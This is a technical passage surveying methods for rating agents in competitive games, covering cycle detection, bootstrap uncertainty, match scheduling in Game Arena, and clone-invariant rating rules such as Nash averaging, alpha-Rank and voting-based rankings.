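Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that Elo does preserve a transitive order if the evaluator first transforms the payoffs in a suitable way. In the 51% and 99% example, a transformation that shrinks large margins enough would put A back in first place, because A beats two opponents and B beats only one. Their method trains a neural network to split a game into transitive and cyclic parts, giving priority to who beats whom over the size of the win. The drawback is that the usual formula no longer converts a rating difference directly into a win probability.

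### The disc-game decomposition

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and describe the whole table with pairs of numbers. In a disc game, each agent has a pair (u, v), and

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\left(u_i v_j - v_i u_j\right)$$

This is mElo's extra term on its own. It can describe either a cycle or an order, depending on where the origin lies relative to a rubber band stretched around the agents, plotted as points. If the origin lies inside the band, the agents surround it, and each one beats its neighbour all the way round in a single cycle. If the origin lies outside, all the points fit within half a turn around it, so their angles put them in order and the game is transitive. The only other case is when the origin falls exactly on the band.

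For a transitive disc game, it is always possible to rotate the axes so that every v is positive. The formula then becomes

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\left(v_i v_j (s_i - s_j)\right), \qquad s_i = u_i / v_i$$

Bertrand and colleagues call s an agent's strength and v its consistency. Strength alone determines who is the favourite. Consistency determines how reliably an agent beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When every v is 1, the model is the same as Elo.

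The 60% example fits exactly, with strengths of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 and consistencies of 1, 2 and 1. A against B gives 1 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and A against C gives 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, so both come out at 60%. None of this table now counts as cyclic. (A single disc game can reproduce any table for three agents, so the exact fit is no achievement in itself.)

Larger tables need several disc games added together on the log-odds scale, up to one for every two agents. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of these disc games can be transitive. The decomposition makes the lists of u and v values from different disc games orthogonal, which means that the entry-by-entry products of any two lists sum to zero. If two of the disc games were transitive, both could have all their v values positive, and the products of those values couldn't sum to zero. Bertrand and colleagues therefore call the whole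 game transitive if its largest disc game is transitive.

This criterion can label a game transitive even when some of its agents form a cycle, because it depends only on the largest pattern in the results. For the four invented agents, the largest disc game accounts for 81% of the squared size and is transitive, with the order A, B, C, D. It predicts that A beats C 59% of the time. In the full game, however, the three best agents form a cycle.

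### How well it predicts real games

To compare the methods, Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in each payoff table, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden entries. Most of the tables came from computer programs playing small games. On average, the disc decomposition predicted better than mElo while using fewer numbers per agent. Its advantage was largest in Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker.

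Using more numbers per agent didn't always improve the predictions. On tables of pure noise, the larger models fitted the noise and predicted worse. They also predicted no better for Connect Four and one version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for this.

In a simulation where the log-odds were an equal mixture of an Elo game and a cyclic disc game, Elo had a mean squared error of 0.036 on the hidden entries. One disc game barely improved on that, with 0.034, because one component can't describe both an order and a cycle of similar size. Two disc games reduced the error to 0.0025, which is a typical error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 19 for Elo.

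They then analysed games between people, using 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Most pairs of players had met rarely or never, so they kept only the pairs with many games. With more than 80 games per pair, the main component for chess was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even when they required more than 200 games per pair. For StarCraft, the extra consistency number made the model overfit until they added a penalty that pulled every agent's consistency towards 1. With the penalty, the model could predict better than Elo, but by a smaller margin than for the computer programs.

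The human results support the claim that, among strong players who meet often, the largest pattern in the results is a ranking. They provide little evidence about weaker players or pairs who avoid each other.

### Are cycles most common in the middle?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the amount of cycling among agents depends on their skill. They argue that in games people enjoy, very weak agents lose to almost everyone and very strong agents play alike, while middling agents have many different styles that counter one another. With skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game has the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

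They backed this with a theorem about how large cycles can get. Suppose two agents can send each other n bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then, for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce it. These strategies work like the earlier chess programs that resign to opponents on a fixed list. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go allows about 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The theorem shows that long cycles exist, but a tournament may not include the strategies that form them.

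For evidence on more ordinary agents, they studied nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these they did the following:

1. They created 2,000 programs by varying how far a search algorithm looked ahead, with 50 random seeds for each setting. Some of the programs were trying to lose.
2. Every pair played twice, swapping who went first. After removing duplicates, about 1,000 programs per game remained.
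3. They counted how many three-agent cycles each program belonged to.
4. They also sorted the programs into Nash clusters. The top cluster contains the programs used in a Nash equilibrium, here a mixture of programs that no single program beats on average. Removing these and repeating the calculation gives the second cluster, and so on.

A large cluster means many programs counter one another at about the same level. The four invented agents form two clusters, {A, B, C} and {D}. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate skill. But the strongest programs didn't always form a single-member cluster. Even in 3×3 Go, some variety of style remained at the top. Blotto was an exception because its clusters kept growing with skill, and Kuhn poker looked similar.

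The ninth game was StarCraft II, with about 900 agents from the training of the program AlphaStar. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that this shape partly reflects how the agents were trained. AlphaStar's developers trained new agents to beat the earlier ones, but the earlier ones never learned to defend themselves, so they look as if they were designed to lose.

A more basic problem is that the cycle count would tend to produce this shape anyway. An agent in a three-agent cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other. An agent that beats s of its n − 1 opponents and loses to the rest can therefore belong to at most s(n − 1 − s) such cycles. Among 1,000 agents, one that beats 500 others can be in up to 249,500 cycles, while one that beats 990 can be in at most 8,910. Czarnecki and colleagues also found the spinning top in random payoff tables, where each agent had a random skill and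 each pairing had some random noise. They explain that most agents have middling skill, so an agent in the middle has more opponents close enough in skill for noise to create cycles. They present this as a possible model of games of skill, but it also means that finding the shape is weak evidence for the explanation based on playing styles.

### Later evidence from human players and similar agents

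Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion human games from two online chess sites. In every year they examined, the clusters were largest and the cycles most numerous at ratings between 1300 and 1700. They suggest that players get stuck at that level partly because they have to learn to beat many different styles to improve.

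The study's evidence is less direct than its size suggests. Its agents are rating bands rather than individual players, so a cycle means that players in one band on average beat those in a second, who beat those in a third, who beat those in the first. This averaging largely cancels out differences in style within a band. Where no games existed between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle by itself. The peak lies where most of the players are, as the crowding explanation predicts. The results fit the spinning top, but they don't rule out that simpler explanation.

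*JiangJun* (2023), a project to build a strong program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), used the same two measures and also found cycles in real-world play.

*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives another reason why cycles might be rare. It shows that as competitors become more alike, their results approach a perfect order in expectation, provided that an agent's results change smoothly as the agent changes. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. If the log-odds are nearly a straight-line function of the differences between two agents, each agent has a rating and additivity nearly holds.

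If cycles disappear because agents are similar, rather than because they are strong, an evaluator should be able to rank successive versions of one model easily at any level of skill. A pool of strong agents built in very different ways could still contain cycles.

### Choosing a measure

The measures answer different questions, as the four invented agents show:

| Question | Measure | Result for A, B, C and D |
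|---|---|---|
| Do the pairwise winners fit one order? | STG | 0.75, with one cycle |
| Does one rating per agent predict the win rates? | Cyclic share and prediction errors | 20%, with errors of up to 17 points |
| Is the largest pattern an order? | Main disc game | Yes, with 81% of the squared size |
| Which agents counter one another? | Nash clusters | A, B and C together, then D |

An evaluator who only wants to publish an order should check the triples first. If every triple fits, the evaluator can publish a ranking even when the cyclic share is large, because the whole remainder must then come from margins. If some triples fail, the clusters show whether the failures are among the top agents, where they affect the choice of a winner, or further down.

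Publishing ratings requires more, since readers will use them to calculate win probabilities. The cyclic share is a useful summary here, but the errors for individual pairings are easier to interpret and show which pairings the ratings predict badly. Log-odds also become unusable when one agent wins every match against another, as the policy version of AlphaGo did against Zen, because they are infinite. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this by fitting the predicted probabilities directly to the win rates.

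mElo or several disc games may predict particular matches better than Elo. The evaluator should choose the number of components by how well they predict held-out results, because adding components always gives a closer fit to the known results.

When ratings are only a step towards another conclusion, it is enough to check that cycles didn't produce that conclusion. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Elo to study how skill at the board game Hex grows with computing power. Worried that cycles might have distorted the ratings, Jones rated every agent again using only its games against one top agent. The new curves were noisier but had the same form, so the main finding held, although the gain from ten times more computing power rose from about 510 Elo points to 600. The check is limited because games against a single opponent can't reveal a cycle, and choosing a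 different opponent might have changed the order of some agents.

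## Telling real cycles from too few matches

Most of the payoff tables so far have held true win rates. A tournament only estimates them, and errors in the estimates can create a false cycle or hide a real one.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call a test reliable if its result is close to the true value. Let Υ be an agent's true ability and Υ̂ the result of one run of the test. Over many repetitions, the test error is

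$$TE = \text{mean}\big[(\hat\Upsilon - \Upsilon)^2\big] = \big(\text{mean}[\hat\Upsilon] - \Upsilon\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat\Upsilon)$$

The first term, the squared bias, measures systematic error, and the second, the variance, measures random error. Reliability can be any decreasing function of the error, such as $e^{-TE}$, and efficiency is reliability divided by the time the test takes.

More matches reduce only the variance. The agent in the noughts-and-crosses example had an ability of 0.2 with equal slot weights but averaged 0.5 when it moved first. If the agent always moves first and its score in a single match has a standard deviation of 0.8, then after 25 matches the variance is 0.64/25, or about 0.026, and the squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09. After 2,500 matches, the variance is only about 0.0003, but the squared bias is still 0.09.

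Efficiency doesn't help to decide how many matches to play. For an unbiased test of n equally long matches, it is proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2/n}/n$, where σ² is the variance of one match. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so σ² can't exceed 1, and the formula is always highest for a single match. In the example, it gives 0.53 for one match and 0.04 for 25. Efficiency is more useful for comparing two tests of the same length, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo do informally when they warn against opponents so strong or weak that the agent's actions hardly matter.

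The 2014 paper also warns that an unreliable test may have different properties from the definition it approximates, which matters a great deal for STG.

### What coin flips look like

Suppose three equally good agents play an odd number of games per pair, with no draws. Luck alone decides who wins more games in each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns of winners. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction. The expected STG is therefore 0.75, although the true STG is 0 because equal agents tie.

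The average stays at 0.75 for larger pools, but a perfect order quickly becomes unlikely. There are n! possible orders and $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible patterns of results, so the chance that n equal agents appear perfectly ordered is $n!/2^{n(n-1)/2}$:

| Equal agents | Triples | Expected cycles | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12% |
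| 8 | 56 | 14 | 0.015% |

A perfect order is therefore weak evidence that some agents are better than others when there are only three or four of them, but it would be strong evidence among eight agents with separate matches for each pair.

Ties change the baseline. If the three equal agents play two games per pair, each pair ties half the time, so expected STG drops to 0.09 and expected PG rises to 0.97. An evaluator whose games can be drawn, or who schedules an even number of games per pair, should simulate coin flips with the actual schedule instead of using 0.75.

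### False cycles and false orders

Now suppose the agents really do fit an order. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. After one game per pair, a cycle can appear in two ways:

$$0.55 \times 0.55 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.45 \times 0.60 \approx 0.24$$

That is hardly different from the result for three equal agents. For longer series, the same calculation uses each agent's chance of winning most of the games. The table's last column gives the chance of seeing a cycle when the cycle is real, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 55% of the time.

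| Games per pair | Right order | Wrong order | False cycle | Real cycle appears as a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 58% | 24% | 26% |
| 11 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 51 | 54% | 37% | 9% | 46% |
| 101 | 70% | 26% | 4% | 60% |
| 301 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 88% |

With one game per pair, an observed cycle is almost no evidence of a real one, because it is about equally likely whether or not a real cycle exists. With 101 games per pair, false cycles are rare, but a wrong order still appears a quarter of the time, so an evaluator who plays only until the cycles disappear will often stop with the wrong ranking. The real cycle would also look like an order 40% of the time with 101 games per pair.

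Chance errors in the win rates also bias STG. For the ordered agents, the average measured STG is 0.76 after one game per pair and 0.96 after 101, always below the true value of 1. For the real cycle, the average is too high. Averaging the STG of many small tournaments reduces the noise but not the bias, so the evaluator should pool the matches before testing the triples.

### Resampling the matches

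Repeating a large tournament a thousand times is impractical, but an evaluator can approximate it with the bootstrap. A computer draws N games at random from a log of N games, putting each one back before the next draw, so some games appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It recalculates the ratings from this sample and repeats the procedure, perhaps 1,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of an agent's ratings is its bootstrap interval. The evaluator can also count the cycles in each sample.

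The bootstrap estimates variance and can't detect bias. If an agent always moved first, it also moves first in every resample. The bootstrap also works badly with very few games. An agent that won all ten of its games wins all ten in every resample, so the interval for its win rate has no width.

Resampling single games assumes that the games are independent. Poker hands in Game Arena are not, because they are played in episodes of 100 and the models remember the earlier hands of an episode, including the cards both players held. A model that misreads its opponent early on may lose money for the rest of the episode. If hands in an episode have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + 99ρ times what it would be for independent hands. With ρ at 0.01, that factor is almost 2, so 180,000 hands give an average about as precise as 90,000 independent ones would. Doerschuk-Tiberi and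 colleagues therefore resample whole episodes, and each model has about 1,800 of them.

The choice of unit can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later report on Game Arena that covers 39 models and ten games, compared several units. Counting each two-against-two game as four results shrank the average interval from 13.8 to 12.7 Elo points without adding any games. Keeping the two halves of a mirrored game together also narrowed the intervals, by 10% in poker and 12% in a bargaining game, but this gain in precision is real because luck partly cancels between the halves.

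### No cycles in Game Arena's Werewolf

The clearest evidence on cycles among language models comes from Game Arena's eight-player Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted a win for one model over another whenever the first model's side won and the second's lost. For each pair of models, they drew an arrow from the one with more such wins to the other. In the full set of 31,472 games, the arrows among the eight models formed no cycle.

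They then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of 31,472 games each and found 47 cycles in total, an average of 0.047 per sample, so at least 953 samples had none. When they cut the samples to 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048. Even if all of these were three-model cycles, they would make up less than 4% of the 56 triples, far below the 25% that coin flips produce. But someone who stopped after 1,000 games could easily have reported a cycle that the full data doesn't contain.

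Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked second, third and fourth, are the models most likely to form these cycles. Across the samples, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's rank ran from second to fourth, overlapping both of the others. No other three models had ranks this close. The absence of cycles also doesn't settle the order of these three, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 were only two Elo points apart.

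The way Werewolf produces pairwise results makes cycles less likely. If every model held exactly one seat in every game, the games that A and B both won or both lost would cancel out, so A's wins over B minus B's wins over A would equal A's total wins minus B's total wins. Ranking the models by total wins would then fit every pair, and a cycle would be impossible whatever the models' styles. In Game Arena, one model can hold several seats in a game, which leaves room for the cycles in the resamples. But most comparisons still share games, so finding no cycle here is weaker evidence than finding none in a table of separate head-to-head matches.

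The result covers only one game and eight models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for chess or poker, where there is more reason to look for cycles. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most money in the poker competition, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Results against particular opponents can therefore differ sharply from the overall ranking, although this example isn't a cycle. In chess, each pair played only 40 games. If there were no draws, a model with a true win rate of 55% would fail to win more than half of those games almost a third of the time.

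### How quickly different methods find the right order

The number of matches an evaluator needs also depends on how the rating method uses them. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in a setting they call active evaluation. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives a score for each agent, and produces a new ranking. The researchers compare every ranking with the true one, using an error measure that runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many of the top k agents the ranking misses with how many pairs among the true top k it puts in the wrong order. Averaging the error over all rounds favors methods that get the order right early.

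In the synthetic experiments, eight agents faced 50 tasks. A computer drew a true order at random, then gave each task its own order, more or less similar to the true one. Scores were noisy, with a standard deviation of 20 on tasks whose average scores ranged from 0 to 100. For the second experiment, the researchers used published means and standard deviations for eight agents on 57 Atari video games and generated scores from them. The table shows average errors over 10,000 rounds for the top three agents:

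| Method | Similar tasks | Varied tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 (online version) |

An average error of 0.009 over 10,000 rounds is equivalent to being completely wrong for 90 rounds and perfect for the rest. Nash averaging, which weights tasks by solving a game between agents and tasks, had an error equivalent to 1,240 completely wrong rounds. It tends to concentrate on tasks where the agents score badly, and these can be unrepresentative. Proportional representation chooses tasks that reflect the variety of rankings the tasks produce, which helped most when those rankings conflicted.

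Simple averaging was the best method on similar tasks and the worst on Atari. Elo was never the best, but it did well everywhere. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that it is consistently reliable in practice despite its known theoretical failures. Elo uses only which agent scored higher, so one game with unusual scores can't dominate the ranking. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which fits ratings by minimising a smoothed count of pairwise disagreements, clearly beat Elo on Atari.

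I would give that last result less weight than its figures alone would justify. Atari has no known true ranking of agents, so the reference is the ranking that disagrees least with those from the 57 games. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises nearly the same disagreement, which gives it an advantage. The reference is also hard to match, because 15 of the 57 games disagree with it on at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents.

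The evidence for Elo is also limited. The agents never played each other; a "win" meant a higher score on the same task. The synthetic data always had a true order, so the experiments can't show what Elo does when the agents' true results form a cycle. The Elo runs also used agents chosen uniformly at random, which avoids the lopsided schedules and duplicate opponents that can distort Elo ratings. The experiments support only the conclusion that Elo quickly finds the order when one exists and the schedule is balanced.

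### Deciding how many matches to run

The number of matches depends above all on how close the agents are. This table gives the approximate number of independent matches, without draws, for an 80% chance of showing at the usual 5% level that a pair isn't even:

| True win rate of the better agent | Matches needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Halving a win rate's gap from 50% roughly quadruples the number of matches needed, so giving every pair the same number wastes most of them on lopsided pairings. To avoid this, Plomecka and colleagues built a scheduler for Game Arena that repeatedly fits an Elo-type model and calculates the confidence that each pair is ranked in the right order. Above a confidence of 0.95, the scheduler lowers the pair's target number of games, so a target of 100 falls to 78 at 0.98 and to 48 at 0.99. The system played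 147,015 games instead of 384,200. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

The method was checked on a completed chess tournament with 6,120 games between 18 models. Replaying the scheduler on the recorded games used only 1,462 of them and put 1.1% of pairs of models in a different order from the full tournament, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly.

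The scheduler is less suitable for finding cycles, because it assumes one rating per model and uses results against other opponents as evidence about a pair. In the four-agent example, where Elo wrongly ranks A above C, the scheduler could, with a large enough budget, rate that order as near-certain and stop pairing the two. This problem can't appear in the simulated tests, because they draw every result from an Elo-type model. Miscounting matches is another risk. The live scheduler counted each team game as four results, and in simulations of a team word game this raised the share of high-confidence pairs ranked in the wrong order from 0.26% to 1.68%.

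Plomecka and colleagues say that their match limits are practical settings, not the product of a statistical calculation. An evaluator who also wants to detect cycles can proceed as follows:

1. Decide the smallest difference that matters, and use the table to see what it costs. If 52% against 48% makes no practical difference, don't pay to detect it.
2. Choose the independent unit, such as a pair of games with slots swapped or a mirrored pair of poker episodes, and count the budget in those units.
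3. Give every pair the same minimum number of units, including pairs that look lopsided. Without direct matches, a cycle can't show up.
4. Bootstrap the results by unit. Record how often each pair keeps the same leader and how often each triple forms a cycle.
5. Add matches to the unsettled pairs, and to all three pairings of any suspected cycle.
6. Stop when every interval either excludes 50% or lies inside the range that counts as equal. If the budget runs out first, report the remaining pairs as unsettled. Even after 147,015 games, Game Arena's combined ranking of 39 models separated only 11 of the 38 neighbouring pairs.
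7. Check a suspected cycle with new matches. Ten agents form 120 triples, and the one that looks most cyclic probably owes some of that to luck.

Confirming a cycle also takes more matches than confirming a single pairing, because all three results have to hold. The cycle in the four-agent example has win rates of 70%, 70% and 60%. Playing 47, 47 and 190 matches gives an 80% chance of confirming each result, but only a 51% chance of confirming all three. Raising that to 80% takes about 70, 70 and 290 matches. D loses to each of the other agents 80% of the time, so its three pairings need only about 20 matches each.

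## Choosing the opponents and the rule that turns results into ratings

Extra matches make each pairing's result more certain, but they don't determine how much each pairing should count. In a round-robin, the list of entrants determines that weight, because each entrant adds an opponent to everyone else's average.

### Copies of one agent can change who comes first

Suppose someone enters exact copies of A in the four-agent tournament. The copies win half of their matches against A and against each other. No agent plays any differently from before, but the mean win rates change:

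| Copies of A added | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.200 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.200 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.580 | 0.200 | A and C tie, then B, D |
| 3 | 0.567 | 0.450 | 0.583 | 0.200 | C, A, B, D |

A copy of A helps C, which beats it 60% of the time, and hurts B, which beats it only 30% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to a full round-robin change order in the same way. B's developer could exploit this by entering one copy of C, which would put B first with a mean of 0.625.

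Copies of an agent also distort predicted win rates when the agents have a clear order, with no cycles. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three agents predict that A beats C 78% of the time, which is already too low because no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to 63%, because most of the data then comes from matches against B, in which A and C do almost equally well. With still more copies, it would approach 57%. The ratings keep the agents in the right order throughout. Multidimensional Elo, an extension that can model cycles, is open to the same manipulation.

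Whether a rule should ignore copies depends on what the pool represents. If four in seven of an agent's future opponents will play like A, then C is the best choice, and the mean win rate with three added copies is the right measure. In the terms of the 2014 definition, the copies correctly raise A's line-up weight. But if the copies are there only because one developer entered four versions of the same model, they shouldn't affect the other agents' ratings. A rule has clone invariance if adding copies of an agent doesn't change the other agents' ratings.

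### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to be clone invariant. The rule takes the payoff table of a two-player game and treats the choice of agent as a game in itself. Two choosers each pick an agent, possibly at random, and a chooser's payoff is the margin of its agent over the other one. Here the margin is the win rate minus 50%. (Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds, which give almost the same weights in this example.)

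In a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither chooser can gain by choosing differently. The equilibrium gives each agent j a weight $w_j$, and an agent's rating is its average margin against the weighted mixture:

$$n_i = \sum_j w_j \,(p_{ij} - 0.5)$$

For the four agents, the weights are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D. A gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from its wins over B and loses 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to C, so its rating is 0. B and C are also rated 0, and D is rated −0.3. If someone enters a copy of A, the two versions get 0.2 each of A's 0.4 weight, and every rating stays the same. Other ways of splitting the 0.4 are also equilibria, so the rule specifies the most evenly spread equilibrium, which is always unique.

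A near-copy changes very little in this example. If the new version of A also beats the old one 51% of the time, it takes over the whole weight of 0.4, and the old version's rating drops from 0 to −0.004.

Computing the weights is cheap, since a standard method called linear programming finds an equilibrium. The rule has two serious weaknesses, however.

When one agent beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, so the results among the rest don't affect the ratings. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Mean win rate put B first. Nash averaging correctly puts A first, but it rates B and C equally at −0.01.

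The ratings can also jump after a small change in the data. If A beat C 51% of the time in the four-agent example, instead of 40%, A would be the favourite against every other agent and get all the weight in the equilibrium. B's rating would drop from 0 to −0.2, although none of B's own results had changed. Chance can produce such a jump in a small tournament. With a true win rate of 40% against C, A would still be ahead after 20 matches about 13% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove only that the old equilibrium mixture remains hard to beat after a small change in the table, and they acknowledge that the equilibrium itself can move abruptly.

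### Alpha-Rank

Nash averaging works only for two players with opposed interests. In other games, computing a Nash equilibrium can be intractable, and there may be many with no obvious way to choose among them. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a model of evolution. For a symmetric two-player game, it works as follows:

1. Imagine a population of m members who all use the same agent.
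2. One member switches to another agent, picked at random.
3. Members tend to copy whoever does better, so the newcomer either takes over the population or dies out.
4. The process repeats indefinitely, and an agent's rating is the share of time that the population spends using it.

If Δ is the newcomer's win rate against the current agent minus the current agent's win rate against the newcomer, the newcomer takes over with probability

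$$\rho = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1 - e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

or 1/m if the two are equal. The parameter α controls how strongly success affects copying. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that the long-run shares always exist and are unique. They recommend starting with a small α and raising it until the ranking stops changing.

With a population of 50, the four agents get these shares:

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
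|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| α = 10 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Very large α | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Very large α, one copy of A added | 0.20 (and 0.20 for the copy) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

At α = 1, A ranks first because C beats it by only a small margin and so takes a long time to displace it. At a very large α, only who wins each matchup matters, not the margin, and the three agents in the cycle tie.

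The last row shows that α-Rank isn't clone invariant, as *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also states. With two versions of A among the possible newcomers, a population that uses B switches to one of them twice as fast. It then moves on to C, which ends up with twice the share of any other agent.

α-Rank has the advantage of allowing any number of slots, and the slots can differ. When they do, it uses one population per slot and rates whole line-ups. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) uses this to find which styles of play work well together when agents have to colour a graph jointly. Computing time grows only polynomially with the number of line-ups, but that number grows very fast. Eight models in eight slots can form 16.8 million line-ups.

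At a large α, noise is as much of a problem for α-Rank as for Nash averaging. If A finishes ahead of C by chance, A beats everyone and its share rises from one third to one. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) studies α-Rank when the payoff table is only an estimate.

### Treating matches as votes

Lanctot and colleagues' 2023 paper borrows rules from elections. Each match or task counts as a voter, and the order in which the agents finish is its ballot. The evaluator then chooses a voting rule by its properties, three of which matter most here:

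- Condorcet consistency: an agent that beats every other agent head to head comes first.
- Clone consistency: adding near-duplicates doesn't change the outcome.
- Population consistency: an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of results also wins when the evaluator combines them.

A rule must involve chance to have both Condorcet and population consistency. Points systems, such as those that give more points for a higher finish, have population consistency but may not rank first an agent that beats every other agent head-to-head.

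Ranked pairs, a rule with the other two properties, goes through the pairings from the most decisive to the least and accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle. For the four agents, it accepts the three wins over D at 80%, then A over B and B over C at 70%. It rejects C's 60% win over A, so the order is A, B, C, D. Adding copies of A doesn't change this order, because C's wins over them are also the weakest in their cycles. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of agents, which is manageable for most tournaments.

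The rule always produces an order, even when little evidence supports it. If A's measured win rate against B dropped from 70% to 59%, this result would become the weakest in the cycle, and the order would change from A, B, C to B, C, A.

Maximal lotteries have all three properties because they return a set of weights instead of a single winner. The rule subtracts the votes against an agent from the votes for it in each pairing, then finds the equilibrium of the resulting game. With equal numbers of matches per pair, this is the same calculation as Nash averaging on win margins, so the weights are again 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two methods differ when agents are scored on tasks. A maximal lottery uses only which agent did better on each task, so the scores don't need a common scale. Nash averaging does need a common scale, and on the raw scores of 54 Atari video games it would put all its weight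 on the skiing game, where every agent scores below −10,000.

To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and run the lottery again on the remaining agents. This sorts the four agents into two levels, {A, B, C} and {D}. They also publish a score that adds an agent's weight to its level. A and C would score 1.4, B 1.2 and D 1.0. Adding one copy of A would reduce A's score to 1.2, so the score isn't clone invariant and the levels are safer to report.

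The weights in a maximal lottery can jump, as they can in Nash averaging. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that a change in the mix of voters can shift the weights sharply, and proposes choosing the weights with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Another voting rule, Kemeny-Young, picks the order that contradicts the fewest results. If each pair of the four agents plays 100 matches, the order A, B, C, D contradicts 180 of the 600 results, and the next best orders contradict 200. The rule isn't clone invariant. Adding one copy of A makes an order led by C as good as the one led by A, and adding two copies puts C first.

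Finding the best order exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Li and colleagues compared 16 game-playing programs, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. They used Soft Condorcet Optimization instead, counting each game's α-Rank ranking as one vote.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, introduced this method. It gives each agent a rating θ within a fixed range and minimises

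$$\sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

where N(a, b) is the number of ballots that put a above b. The fraction is close to 0 when a's rating is well above b's and close to 1 when it is well below. The sum is therefore a smoothed count of contradicted results, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. Because the count is smooth, a computer can improve the ratings step by step, even after every single game.

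Soft Condorcet Optimization can rank agents differently from Elo. For example, if two ballots rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B, then C beats both A and B by three votes to two, while A beats B on every ballot. Elo puts A first because A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins only 6. Soft Condorcet Optimization finds the order C, A, B, which contradicts only four comparisons, fewer than any other order. Lanctot and colleagues prove that an agent that beats all the others gets the highest possible rating at the true minimum of the method's loss.

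The function can have several low points, so the computer may not reach that minimum. On 12,680 sets of ballots from elections, sports and other sources, the method put the head-to-head winner first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500. A variant with a single low point avoids this problem but lacks the guarantee, and it puts A first in the five-ballot example.

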